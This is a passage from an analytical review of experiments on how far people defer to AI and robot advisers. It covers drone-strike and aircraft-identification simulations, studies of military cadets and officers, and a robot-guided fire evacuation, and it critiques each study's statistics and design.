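Most of the conclusions still hold, because reversing both the outcome and the categories leaves the direction of an effect unchanged. But the tests of robot type would mean something different. The significant results for identification (p = 0.011 for the humanoid and p < 0.001 for the talking device) would come mostly from trials where the robot *agreed*, when people stuck to their answers slightly more reliably with a talking robot than with the text box. When the robot disagreed, neither talking robot differed significantly from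 the text box (p = 0.33 and 0.24). For the missile decision, both differences are barely significant (p = 0.048 and 0.044).

The raw percentages, which don't depend on how the categories were numbered, are also a reason for caution. Each robot disagreed with its group between 830 and 880 times. Even if every disagreement were independent, the largest gap between two robots, 3.8 percentage points, would have a standard error of 2.3 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

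The missile model's coefficients also imply that when the robot agreed, people acted against their first identification in only one or two trials in a hundred. Refusal to kill on principle therefore explains very little of the 61.9% and 66.7% force reversal rates.

Humanlike behaviour had a mixed effect on confidence. When people kept their answer, their confidence fell by 10.6 points if the humanoid had disagreed and 7.1 points if the text box had, as the researchers had predicted. When people changed their answer to match, their confidence rose by 2.6 points with the humanoid and 6.8 points with the text box, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

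The experiment may also have been a weak test of human likeness. Participants rated all three robots below the midpoint of the humanlikeness scale, and their ratings differed by at most 0.3 points. Later work from the same laboratory found a clearer effect. In *Physical anthropomorphism (but not gender presentation) influences trust in household robots*, Holbrook, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they would trust robots with things like valuables, passwords, pets and children. According to The Debrief's *Would You Trust a Robot with Your Secrets?*, participants compared three humanoids with one mechanical-looking robot and trusted the mechanical one less in every caregiving task. They also trusted it less to look after information, even though that task doesn't require hands.

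The two results may be compatible. The drone paper suggests that trust depends on whether a robot seems suited to its task, and a box with cameras seems well suited to classifying pictures. The household study also measured what people said about trust, and its participants had no answer of their own to give up. People can like a robot without doing what it says. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports that users may prefer a more personable AI but are more likely to obey one that sounds robotic.

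Holbrook has since run experiments with virtual-reality fires and shootings. In UC Merced's *How I AI*, an interview about this work, he reports that people were significantly more likely to follow humanoids than mechanical-looking robots, and that in one study more than half delayed their evacuation because a robot told them to stay. The interview does not include sample sizes or the rates for each kind of robot, so these results are hard to compare with those of the drone experiments.

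### Would feedback have changed the result?

Holbrook and colleagues deliberately withheld feedback because people often have to make serious decisions before anyone can know the outcome, as in emergency triage. They add that even later records can mislead, for example when officials assume that everyone killed in a strike was a combatant. With feedback, participants might have seen the robot fail a few times and stopped listening to it.

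Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the effect of feedback. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant, on a question the participant had been unsure about.

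In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates learned the correct answer after each conversation. By the fifth, 95% of those with the reliable adviser adopted its answer, compared with 80% of those whose adviser had been right half the time and 61% of those whose adviser had been wrong all four times. Feedback made a difference, but most people still followed the adviser that had always been wrong, even though they rated it as wrong far more often than the others.

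The half-right adviser most closely resembles the robot in the drone task. Participants who disagreed with it adopted its answer 77% of the time in the first conversation but only 54% of the time by the fourth. On the fifth question, when they were much less sure of themselves, the rate rose back to 80%. Feedback might therefore have reduced deference in the drone task, but some would probably have remained, especially on the pictures that people had barely seen.

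Without feedback, people did not learn which advisers to trust. Jones and colleagues had expected them to pick up on indirect clues, such as an adviser contradicting itself or contradicting something the participants already knew. In their summary of the results, participants without feedback followed the consistently wrong adviser 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38% of the time. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%.

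This weakens the criticism that the drone volunteers should have noticed that their robot was unreliable. They had less information than the participants in these conversations, because the robot gave its verdict without any reasoning. Practice rounds with feedback might not have solved the problem either. Kahn and colleagues gave people five such rounds before the aircraft task, but without the AI adviser, so participants could learn only about their own accuracy, not the AI's.

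Jones and colleagues also offer a way to estimate how often people would switch without any persuasion. They assume that someone who is certain would never switch and that someone with no confidence would switch half the time, which gives a chance rate of (1 − c)/2, where c is confidence from 0 to 1. Average confidence in the drone experiments was 0.55 and 0.56, so the chance rate would be about 22% in both. People reversed their decisions much less often than that when the robot agreed (1.2% and 2.2%) and much more often when it disagreed (58.3% and 67.3%). On this estimate, the robot's disagreement accounts for 36 to 45 percentage points of the reversal rates after disagreement.

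### Would they have given way to a person?

Neither drone experiment included a human adviser. Holbrook and colleagues accept that uncertain people will often change their minds when anyone disagrees with them, but they find it striking how often participants did so, given the stakes and the poor quality of the advice. Their paper's title refers to overtrust in AI, but the results cannot show that participants changed their minds because the adviser was an AI. A person giving the same advice might have changed just as many minds.

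Some evidence suggests that people defer more to machines than to other people. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, people judged a robot to be more confident than another person (54 against 46 on average), although the two performed identically. A drone operator who attributes that extra confidence to a robot would have one more reason to defer to its judgement.

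### Did the robot talk them into firing?

The robot spoke again before the missile decision, so some participants may have fired or withdrawn because of this second comment. Any such effect was probably small, since the reversal rate for missile decisions was 3.6 percentage points higher than for identifications in the first experiment and slightly lower in the second.

The text box displayed its verdict once, without responding to people's choices or thanking them for changing their minds, yet people reversed 65.1% of their identifications when it disagreed. Social pressure from a talking robot therefore cannot have been the main reason people deferred. It might still have had a small effect, since the robot's thanks rewarded people for deferring and could have made them more willing to do it again. Of the tactics Jones and colleagues examined, flattery was most strongly associated with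 successful persuasion.

### Ticks, tildes and real targets

Participants had to remember which symbol had been on a photograph rather than work out whether a man was carrying a rifle or a shovel. Holbrook and colleagues concede this, and write that they wanted to create a sense of grave stakes, not to imitate how armed forces classify targets.

Using a memory test may have raised the reversal rate. People forget which of eight pictures had a tick, but a machine that records images should not, so participants could naturally suppose that the robot knew better. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a study of a family healthcare robot, similarly found that participants tended to follow the robot when it contradicted a person's memory. Many did so even when they suspected a malfunction or outside interference.

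People may not defer as much on questions that call for interpretation. One participant in the military field study *Robots in the moral loop* called the robot "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust it for advice. The drone task involved only intel, because the experimenters had already settled the ethics by telling people to destroy enemies and spare allies.

The 58.3% reversal rate also depends partly on how hard the pictures were. The experimenters ran pilot tests to find pictures that would leave people unsure without reducing them to guessing. People gave way mostly when they were unsure, so easier pictures would have produced fewer reversals. There is no reason to expect the same rate from an operator with a clear video feed.

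The participants were not soldiers either. The first group was 78.5% female, had an average age of 21, and took part for course credit. The second was older and more varied, with an average age of 42, and was paid $4.50 per person. Both groups deferred to the robot most of the time when it disagreed with them, which gives the result some support, and the second experiment appears to be the closest to a direct replication so far. But neither group had relevant training, and Holbrook and colleagues call for studies with military, police and emergency personnel.

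Experience with AI could make people defer to it less often and more selectively. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports how often people switched after an AI disagreed and gave a written explanation. Those with no previous experience of AI switched 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so they barely distinguished good advice from bad. Those with experience switched 51.1% of the time when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

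It is also unclear whether people would behave the same way if lives really depended on their decision. Participants said in interviews and questionnaires that they took the simulation seriously, although the second experiment excluded anyone who reported otherwise. Real stakes could make people defer to the robot more or less. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that stress makes people more inclined to treat a machine as a teammate and trust it. But Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study of military decision-making that found strong algorithm aversion, especially when an attack could cause high collateral damage.

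Holbrook and colleagues suggest reducing deference by making people think for a while before they receive advice, or by showing the advice only when they ask for it. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures of this kind reduced overreliance on an AI. The drone task already included a mild version of the first measure, since participants could study the picture for as long as they liked and had to commit to an answer and a confidence rating before the robot spoke. They still deferred to the robot in most disagreements. Showing advice only on request would be a bigger change, and Holbrook and colleagues did not try it in either of their experiments.

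## Survey experiments that compare AI and human advisers

To test whether people defer to a machine because it is a machine, an experimenter has to give some of them the same advice from a person. Horowitz and Kahn did this in 2022 with an online task in which people judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the task to cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy. People in both studies treated AI and human advisers similarly. The cadets changed their answers less often than civilians of the same age, whether the adviser was an AI or a person.

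### The aircraft task

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative, except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults.

Respondents learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures, with a clear view and no time limit, and found out after each one whether they were right. They then did ten real rounds, with either ten or seven seconds for each picture. In the first five, they could still see enough to find the right answer, but in the last five one of the three features was completely hidden.

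After respondents gave their first answer, a "team member" gave its own verdict. The survey presented this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The messages were identical apart from the word for the adviser. Respondents then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it. In about one round in nine, they read that the team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

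The survey software randomly assigned the adviser, its description and whether its advice was correct. An AI described as "tested" was therefore wrong half the time, as often as an analyst described as still in training.

Most respondents did little better than chance on the practice pictures, getting an average of 2.65 out of five right, compared with 2.5 for coin tosses. Deferring to random advice therefore lowered their accuracy very little. Someone who is initially right 53% of the time and reverses in 46% of disagreements will be right in about 50% of those disagreements. The task is good for studying when people change their minds, but researchers can learn little from it about how much harm this does.

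### What made people change their answers

Respondents reversed their identification in 23% of the rounds with advice. The table gives the estimated effects of three factors on that rate, in percentage points.

| Change | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Harder round instead of easier round | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Adviser "extensively tested" instead of "still in testing" | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| One more practice picture right | −1.1 | −0.8 |

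These effects are small, and all the factors in each model together explain only about 1.5% of the variation in who switched and when. Losing sight of a whole feature may have mattered less than one would expect because participants were already close to guessing and had little certainty to lose.

Respondents who did better in practice deferred less to the AI, as theory recommends, since better judges have less reason to defer. Those who got every practice picture wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. Among those with perfect scores, the rate was about 20% for a well-tested AI and 16% for one still in testing. When the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, respondents switched about 24% of the time whatever their practice score.

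Across the whole sample, people switched their answers most often when the adviser was described as a well-tested human. When the adviser was described as still in testing, they switched more often for an AI than for a human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an inexperienced analyst who might make human mistakes.

Their regression on the full data seems to show a bigger advantage for AI, of 4.5 percentage points, but a gap of about four points would appear even if people treated the two advisers identically. This is because the model includes about 10,000 rounds without any advice, in which nobody could switch. It counts these as rounds without AI, which lowers the average for that group.

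Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who trust AI more rely on it more, but this evidence, too, is weaker than it first looks. They measured general trust in AI with seven statements, such as "Artificial intelligence is exciting". People with above-average trust switched their answers more often when the AI had been tested, while testing made little difference to people with below-average trust. However, a positive view of AI has a negative coefficient in all four of their regressions on AI advice, and one of these coefficients is significant at the 5% level. Unless that table reverses the scale, people who liked AI switched slightly less after controlling for how much they knew about it.

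### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn expected deference to AI to rise and then fall with knowledge of it. People who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who know a little would be overconfident in it, and people who know a lot would understand its limits. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their grasp of a subject.

They scored each respondent's AI background from 0 to 1. The score combined two quiz questions, how much the person had heard or read about AI, and experience with programming and with products that use AI. With other factors held at their averages, the predicted reversal rate after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25% for people in between, and fell to 16% for those with the highest scores.

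The last figure matches the equation's prediction for a perfect score of 1, but the highest score in the summary table is 0.86. At 0.86, the published coefficients give about 20%, the same as at the start of the curve. Few people scored near the top, since the average was 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The unadjusted averages do fall once the score passes about 0.3, so the hump is not just a product of the equation, but how far deference falls among real experts is much less certain.

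When the advice is random, a lower reversal rate is not in itself an improvement, and it matters more whether people reverse right answers or wrong ones. Horowitz and Kahn examined this among respondents who had scored below 60% in practice. Among those with little AI background, about 50% of the switches made on an algorithm's advice corrected a mistake, no better than chance. Among those with the most background, the figure was close to 70%. This is better evidence than the hump that knowledge of AI helps, although it also depends on the small group at the top of the scale.

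### Cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn had justified surveying the general public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do the task differently. Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption at West Point. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. They compared these cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

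The paper contains several measures of how often the two groups changed their answers, and they have different bases.

| Measure | Base | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed their identification | All rounds with advice (6,254 and 2,072) | 23% | 14% |
| Reversed their identification, second count | Not stated | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | Probably all easier rounds with AI advice (1,592 and 516) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
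| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted for personal characteristics | Easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (870 in total) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected right AI advice | As for the 9.0% and 3.9% | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The second pair of reversal rates is about half the first, so the two pairs must be based on different rounds or different definitions of a reversal. In both pairs, the cadets reversed far less often.

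Kahn and colleagues use the second count to compare advisers. Cadets reversed 8.5% of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. Their rates for AI (6.5%) and human (6.1%) advisers did not differ significantly. Civilians reversed 11.7% of the time with well-tested advisers and 11.4% with those still in testing, and 12.1% with AI advisers and 11.1% with human ones. Neither difference was significant.

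The researchers see the cadets' response to testing as a sign of "justified confidence", meaning trust that matches a system's proven accuracy. Paying attention to testing is useful when the results are honest, but in this experiment the description of testing had no connection to accuracy, so paying attention to it did not help the cadets. The response also isn't unique to cadets. In the full nine-country sample, the same description increased reversals by a point or two, an effect that a sample of 702 could easily miss.

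The figures for wrong advice understate the difference between the groups, because wrong advice can only mislead someone who was right to begin with, and cadets were right more often. Cadets got 77% of their practice pictures right, while civilians got 52%. If those rates also held in the easier rounds, civilians gave up about 35% of their right answers when a wrong AI contradicted them, and cadets gave up about 11%.

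Cadets may have been more willing than civilians to accept right advice when they initially disagreed with it, although the two groups rejected right advice at nearly equal rates. Kahn and colleagues conclude that West Point makes cadets less prone to follow bad advice but no more willing to accept good advice. But their count of rejections probably includes people who agreed with the AI from the start, and cadets would have agreed with a correct AI much more often than civilians. Without those cases, cadets rejected right advice in roughly 30 of 60 disagreements, and civilians in roughly 300 of 380.

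That reconstruction assumes that half the advice was right and that practice accuracy carried over, and the cadets' figure comes from very few rounds. It also implies that civilians gave up right answers (35%) more readily than wrong ones (about 20%), which is odd. Either the civilians were most stubborn when they had misunderstood the guide, or the counts contain an error. It is safest to treat the two groups' willingness to accept good advice as unknown.

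### Was it the training?

Kahn and colleagues think military education probably explains why the cadets followed less bad advice, though they say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all cadets about AI and about making decisions with serious consequences. The cadets knew more about AI, with about 14% answering both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.3% of the original 9,000. They were also more enthusiastic about AI's uses and more worried about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed.

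Education about AI in particular does not explain the results well, because it should have made cadets more cautious only toward the AI. Cadets reversed their decisions about half as often as civilians, whether the adviser was an AI (6.5% compared with 12.1%) or a human analyst (6.1% compared with 11.1%).

The earlier curve doesn't support this explanation either. Kahn and colleagues write that cadets start further along it, towards accurate calibration. They changed how the background score was calculated, but with the original weights the cadets' average would be about 0.39, just below the fitted curve's peak at about 0.42. Based on background alone, the cadets should therefore have switched slightly more than the civilians. In the regression that compares the groups directly, AI background has no detectable effect on following wrong advice, and the difference between cadets and civilians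 remains after adjusting for background.

General training in decision-making could still be responsible, since it might make people less likely to change their answers in response to any adviser. But skill at the task could also be responsible. Someone who recognises an aircraft has good reason to keep their answer, and the cadets recognised far more aircraft.

The gap remains when the regression also adjusts for practice scores, which is the best evidence against the skill explanation. However, five two-way choices are a poor test of skill. If all 702 civilians had guessed, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and the actual figure was 25. Most of the variation in the scores was therefore luck, so adjusting for them does little to remove a difference in ability.

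A rough estimate from the larger survey is that skill could explain either a small part or most of the nine-point gap between 23% and 14%. In that survey, each extra correct practice picture lowered the reversal rate by about one percentage point. Cadets got 1.25 more pictures right than civilians, which accounts for a little over one point of the gap. But only about a fifth of the variation in the survey's practice scores seems to reflect real ability. If ability is what matters, its true effect could therefore be five times as large, or between five and seven points. This correction does not apply if what matters is instead the score people saw on the screen.

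The three years between the surveys are a less convincing explanation. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task had not changed and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much, though they concede that some of the cadets' higher AI scores must come from the spread of AI tools after 2022. "An AI algorithm" may well have meant something different to a student in 2025. But a change in how people see AI should have affected the rounds with AI advice much more than those with a human analyst, and the gap was about the same in both.

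Other differences between the two groups are harder to dismiss. West Point selects its students, and those who answered a request from their course director may have tried harder than members of a survey panel. The cadets were at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries, and the regression comparing the two groups does not adjust for nationality. All the cadets had received the training, so the study had no untrained cadets to compare them with. The study shows that these future officers were harder to sway than young civilians, but it doesn't show that West Point caused the difference.

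### Why the rates look lower than in the drone task

The aircraft reversal rates, 23% for civilians and 14% for cadets, are lower than the 58.3% in the first drone experiment. Much of the difference arises because the aircraft rates include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant. If all the switches followed a disagreement, civilians switched in about 46% of disagreements and cadets in about 28%.

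The remaining difference may arise partly because respondents in the easier aircraft rounds could compare the picture with a guide to the three features, while the drone volunteers could check the robot's verdict only against their memory. The drone robots also explained the task aloud, whereas the aircraft adviser was a line of text. The cadets' greater skill would lower their rate further. No experiment has varied these factors within a single task, so their separate effects are unknown.

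### Soldiers deciding whether to strike

The aircraft task ends with an identification and doesn't include a decision about whether to shoot. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, examined use-of-force decisions by Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract reproduced by Schneier on Security, the researchers built a close copy of a real decision-support system for military targeting and used it in two experiments with 2,015 participants.

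*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises the results. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

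This is the clearest evidence so far that military personnel can be more reluctant to act on a machine's judgement than on a person's. The effect of detail suggests that part of this reluctance came from missing information rather than from the use of an algorithm as such. People may assume that an intelligence officer has unstated reasons, but want to see how software reached its conclusion before they accept it.

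"No automation bias" has a narrower meaning here than in the aircraft studies. The researchers compared approval of strikes recommended by an AI and by a human, so the finding means that the AI's recommendations did not get more approval than the human's. People who approved nearly everything from both sources would show no bias on this comparison. The comparison also can't count reversals, because that requires a judgement made before the advice.

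The Israeli result is therefore compatible with the high deference in the drone task, which had no human adviser for comparison. It is also compatible with the cadets' indifference to whether their adviser was an AI. Misidentifying an aircraft in a survey harms nobody, whereas the Israeli participants had to consider civilian deaths, and the preference for human intelligence was strongest when more civilians were at risk. The studies also differed in nationality, experience and type of decision, so the stakes are only one possible explanation for the different results.

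A commenter on the Schneier on Security post who had read the paper adds that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. These influences on the decision to use force are unrelated to the adviser, and an identification task would not measure them.

### What officers say they trust

Other researchers have asked officers about their trust in AI without giving them any advice to follow. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Lushenko's article on the same survey, *Trust but verify* (Modern War Institute), reports that nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings. The officers were a convenience sample.

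Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, including precision, how much control humans had over the technology, how many civilians died and who regulated it. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters while the others vary. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

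Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust. The highest level of deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, to an average of 0.47. Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Trust did not clearly differ by whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or by whether China or Russia also had it.

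Most of these averages are above the midpoint of the scale, although Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical. The averages suggest mild trust that falls sharply when the results are bad. Some officers held stronger views. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", which is close to a definition of algorithm aversion. Another would accept civilian deaths if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers.

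These ratings are a poor guide to how the same officers would respond to a recommendation on a screen. The officers had no judgement of their own to give up, so they could not defer. The descriptions also told them how many civilians had died, which an operator learns only after the strike, if at all. And although the paper is about strategic decisions, the officers rated battlefield technology.

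Lushenko repeated the survey in November 2023 with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. According to the Modern War Institute article, the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentify more targets, particularly if the systems contributed a lot to the mission. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024) notes that researchers often assume junior personnel will trust AI, which seems right here.

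The tolerance for error seems to conflict with the idea that military training makes young people careful with AI. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, but their survey included no mission to weigh against accuracy. The two groups also attended different institutions and answered different questions. A cadet could accept an error-prone system in principle and still overrule it in a particular case.

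Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can endorse systems they do not trust. If officers put a targeting system they distrust into service, the people who then have to judge its recommendations may be much more junior.

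## Simulated patrols, field exercises and staged emergencies

In the drone and aircraft tasks, people had little to go on besides their own glimpse of a target and the adviser's verdict. A soldier on patrol can also look for other signs of danger, and someone escaping a fire can see where the smoke is. Researchers have tried to recreate such situations with a virtual town, a three-month military course and a building full of artificial smoke. The added realism has usually made deference harder to measure. Only the study on the military course recorded people's decisions both before and after the advice. The others recorded how much people said they trusted a robot, or whether they went along with it, which is deference only if they would otherwise have done something else.

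### A robot on patrol

In a simulation from the early 2020s, 118 American psychology students played soldiers who went ahead of a motorcade with a robot partner, looking for terrorist threats. They stopped at 24 street scenes. The designers varied the buildings, objects and people to make the visible danger in each scene low, medium or high. Low-danger scenes had new buildings and one suspicious object, such as an unattended bag, while high-danger scenes had boarded-up windows, more suspicious objects and people who looked ready to riot.

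After about 20 seconds, the robot's verdict appeared as a text message. It labelled seven of the eight low-danger scenes "safe" and seven of the eight high-danger scenes "threat", and split the medium-danger scenes evenly between the two labels. For half the students, the message gave physical evidence, such as an X-ray image of a weapon-shaped object. For the other half, it reported inferences about people, such as stress inferred from the temperature of their faces. The students, who never learned whether the robot was right, then rated how threatening the scene was, how confident they were in the robot's assessment and how likely they would be to act on its recommendation.

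Stated trust, the average of the last two ratings, was about 3.5 out of 5. It was about 4 when the robot's verdict matched the visible danger and about 2.5 when it did not. Trust did not differ overall between the people-reading robot and the sensor robot, although people in an earlier study with written scenarios had trusted physical sensing more. The students may have seen too little difference between the two robots for it to affect their trust. They rated how far the robot was making psychological judgements at an average of 3.24 for the people-reading robot and 2.81 for the sensor robot.

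The researchers see this pattern as broadly rational, because a verdict deserves less trust when the surroundings make it unlikely. A "threat" verdict is more likely to be a false alarm on a quiet street than on a dangerous one, just as it is for the guard on a route where few vehicles are hostile.

But a student who ignored the robot and marked it down whenever it disagreed with them would have produced the same ratings. Ruling this out requires knowing whether the robot's verdict changed how threatening the scene seemed, and the students rated the threat only once, after reading the verdict. The medium-danger scenes could still have given a rough answer, since the robot called half of them safe and half threats, but the researchers reported threat ratings only by level of danger.

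The low trust in surprising verdicts also comes from only two scenes, one at each extreme of danger. In the low-danger scene, seven people stood near a bus stop outside office buildings, and the robot reported a threat. Students trusted this alarm more when it was based on an X-ray image of a weapon than on agitated speech that they could not hear. That may reflect a sensible preference for more concrete evidence, or something odd about this scene.

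### Tool or teammate

The simulation's designers wanted to know whether people think of a robot as an advanced tool or as more like a human teammate. In 2019 they had published a questionnaire on this, the Robot Threat Assessment scale, which describes 20 military and security situations in which a robot investigates a possible threat. The robot uses physical evidence, such as traces of explosives, in ten of them and judges someone's state of mind, for example by detecting aggression in a face, in the other ten. After each description, respondents rate from 1 to 8 how much the robot is making a psychological judgement, how confident they are that it is correct and how likely they would be to act on its recommendation.

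HRI Scale Database's *Robot Threat Assessment (RoTA) Scale*, an expert review in a collection of robot questionnaires, credits the scale with meeting five of 13 good-practice guidelines. The developers defined what they wanted to measure and reported that the answers were consistent with each other. But they did not publish the exact scenarios, and they checked the scale's structure on the same people whose answers had suggested that structure. The reviewers also gave no credit for evidence that the scale measures what it should (validity).

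The patrol simulation provided some of that evidence, though not in the form its designers expected. The scale's confidence and action scores correlated with trust at 0.42 to 0.49 among students with the people-reading robot, but at −0.16 to 0.11 among those with the sensor robot. Even the half of the scale about physical sensing predicted trust only in the people-reading robot. Each group had 59 students, so these estimates are rough, and a measured correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true one of about 0.35.

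If the result holds, people's existing opinions of robots matter more when a robot claims to detect hostile intent than when it claims to detect a gun. Threat identification often requires detecting both, since an armed man may be a farmer guarding his livestock.

Some of the same researchers have since developed the distinction into a theory of how people and robots disagree. *A New Theory of Robot Conflict and Compromise* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) proposes that someone who sees the robot as a tool will treat a disagreement as technical. A guard might think, for instance, that the robot gives too much weight to abandoned bags, and would need to trust its performance to reach a compromise. Someone who sees the robot as a teammate credits it with a mind and interprets the disagreement as a story about the two of them, perhaps that the robot is overcautious or isn't listening.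 Compromise then depends on trust in the relationship.

Matthews and colleagues use the Brunswik lens model to study technical disagreements. The model estimates how much weight each judge gives to each cue. If the guard's threat ratings rise mainly with angry faces and the robot's with abandoned bags, the two may disagree even when they have seen the same things. The researchers study personal conflicts through immersive simulations in which people talk to the robot in ordinary language. The experiments on reversals could not have shown either kind of compromise, because their advisers never changed their verdicts.

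### Cadets and a war dilemma

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) measured whether people changed their decisions. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser in a command-and-control simulation as part of a military strategy course. Researchers randomly assigned 21 cadets to a human adviser and 41 to a Furhat robot, a talking head with a humanlike face. The advisers helped them gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats.

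At the end, the cadets faced a hypothetical war in which they had to choose who would die.

| Option | Who dies | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All soldiers, no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most soldiers, few civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | A balance of both | 5 million |
| 4 | Most civilians, few soldiers | 5 million |
| 5 | All civilians, no soldiers | 4 million |

After they made a first choice, their adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which meant option 5. They chose again. The same adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, which meant option 1, and they chose a third time.

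After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their choice. The median shifted from option 2 to option 3, so many of those who changed moved only part of the way toward the recommended option and did not fully defer to it. One cadet picked "the next best option" because killing only civilians "would make me a monster".

The 48% includes cadets who chose option 5 from the start and had nothing to change. According to the paper's description of the first choices, these cadets made up about a fifth of the sample. If so, 30 of the remaining 50 or so cadets would have changed their choice, or 60%. But the average first choice was about 2.3, which is too low for a fifth to have chosen option 5 unless nearly everyone who picked a middle option picked option 2. The rate among cadets who initially disagreed with the advice is therefore between 48% and 60%.

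When the adviser reversed its recommendation, 28 of the 30 changed again. Across the whole sample, 34 cadets changed at this point, all towards sparing civilians. About a third of the cadets ended up protecting civilians more than they had at the start, and one protected them less.

The advice gave the cadets no new facts, because the options already listed the deaths. A drone volunteer could suppose that the robot had seen the picture better, but the cadets could compare four million deaths with six million themselves. The advice may have drawn their attention to one consideration at a time. In their written reasons, 29 cadets mentioned minimising deaths after the first recommendation and 17 after the second, while mentions of protecting civilians rose from 20 to 35.

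However, no group answered three times without advice. Some cadets might have changed their choice anyway, or guessed that a repeated question called for a different answer. Most of them also already favoured sparing civilians, so the second round of changes, which followed a recommendation to do so, is weaker evidence of the adviser's influence than the first.

The robot and the human adviser swayed cadets about equally often (49% and 48%), but the groups were so small that the data are also compatible with a true difference of 25 percentage points in either direction. It is also unclear whether the three months of teamwork mattered, since every cadet had them. The course called the adviser the SIEMA, and one cadet with a human adviser wrote, "I do not remember who the SIEMA was".

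Participants had to decide who should die in a war, and they knew who was a soldier and who was a civilian. The result is therefore evidence that advice can change how people weigh lives even when they don't have to identify a threat.

### Watching a robot use force

A robot might also make the use-of-force decision itself while people watch. In *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust*, Lyons, Nam and colleagues (2020) showed 316 online participants a two-minute video of an autonomous security robot. The robot dealt with three people, all working for the researchers, and used a non-lethal device against one of them. Participants then rated their trust in the robot and how much they wanted such robots used in public places and in the military.

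Their trust was related to agreeableness, to high expectations of automation and to all-or-none thinking, the belief that a machine either works perfectly or is no use. In the patrol simulation, which measured the same two beliefs about automation, all-or-none thinking went with lower trust (a correlation of −0.27), but high expectations were not detectably related to trust. The patrol students had 24 verdicts to judge the robot by, so their prior expectations may have mattered less.

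Lyons and colleagues measured only stated trust and preferences. Their viewers had not judged whether the person in the video was a threat, so they had no judgement of their own to give up in favour of the robot's. The ratings help show whether the public would accept an armed security robot, but not whether a guard with seconds to decide would overrule one.

### Following a robot out of a fire

*In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes the best-known experiment on trust in robots during emergencies. Forty-two volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled there twice. For others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

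While the volunteers sat in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteers opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it make mistakes. Another 16 people took part in smaller variations. Paul Robinette, who ran the study, told R&D World that across all versions 37 people followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit.

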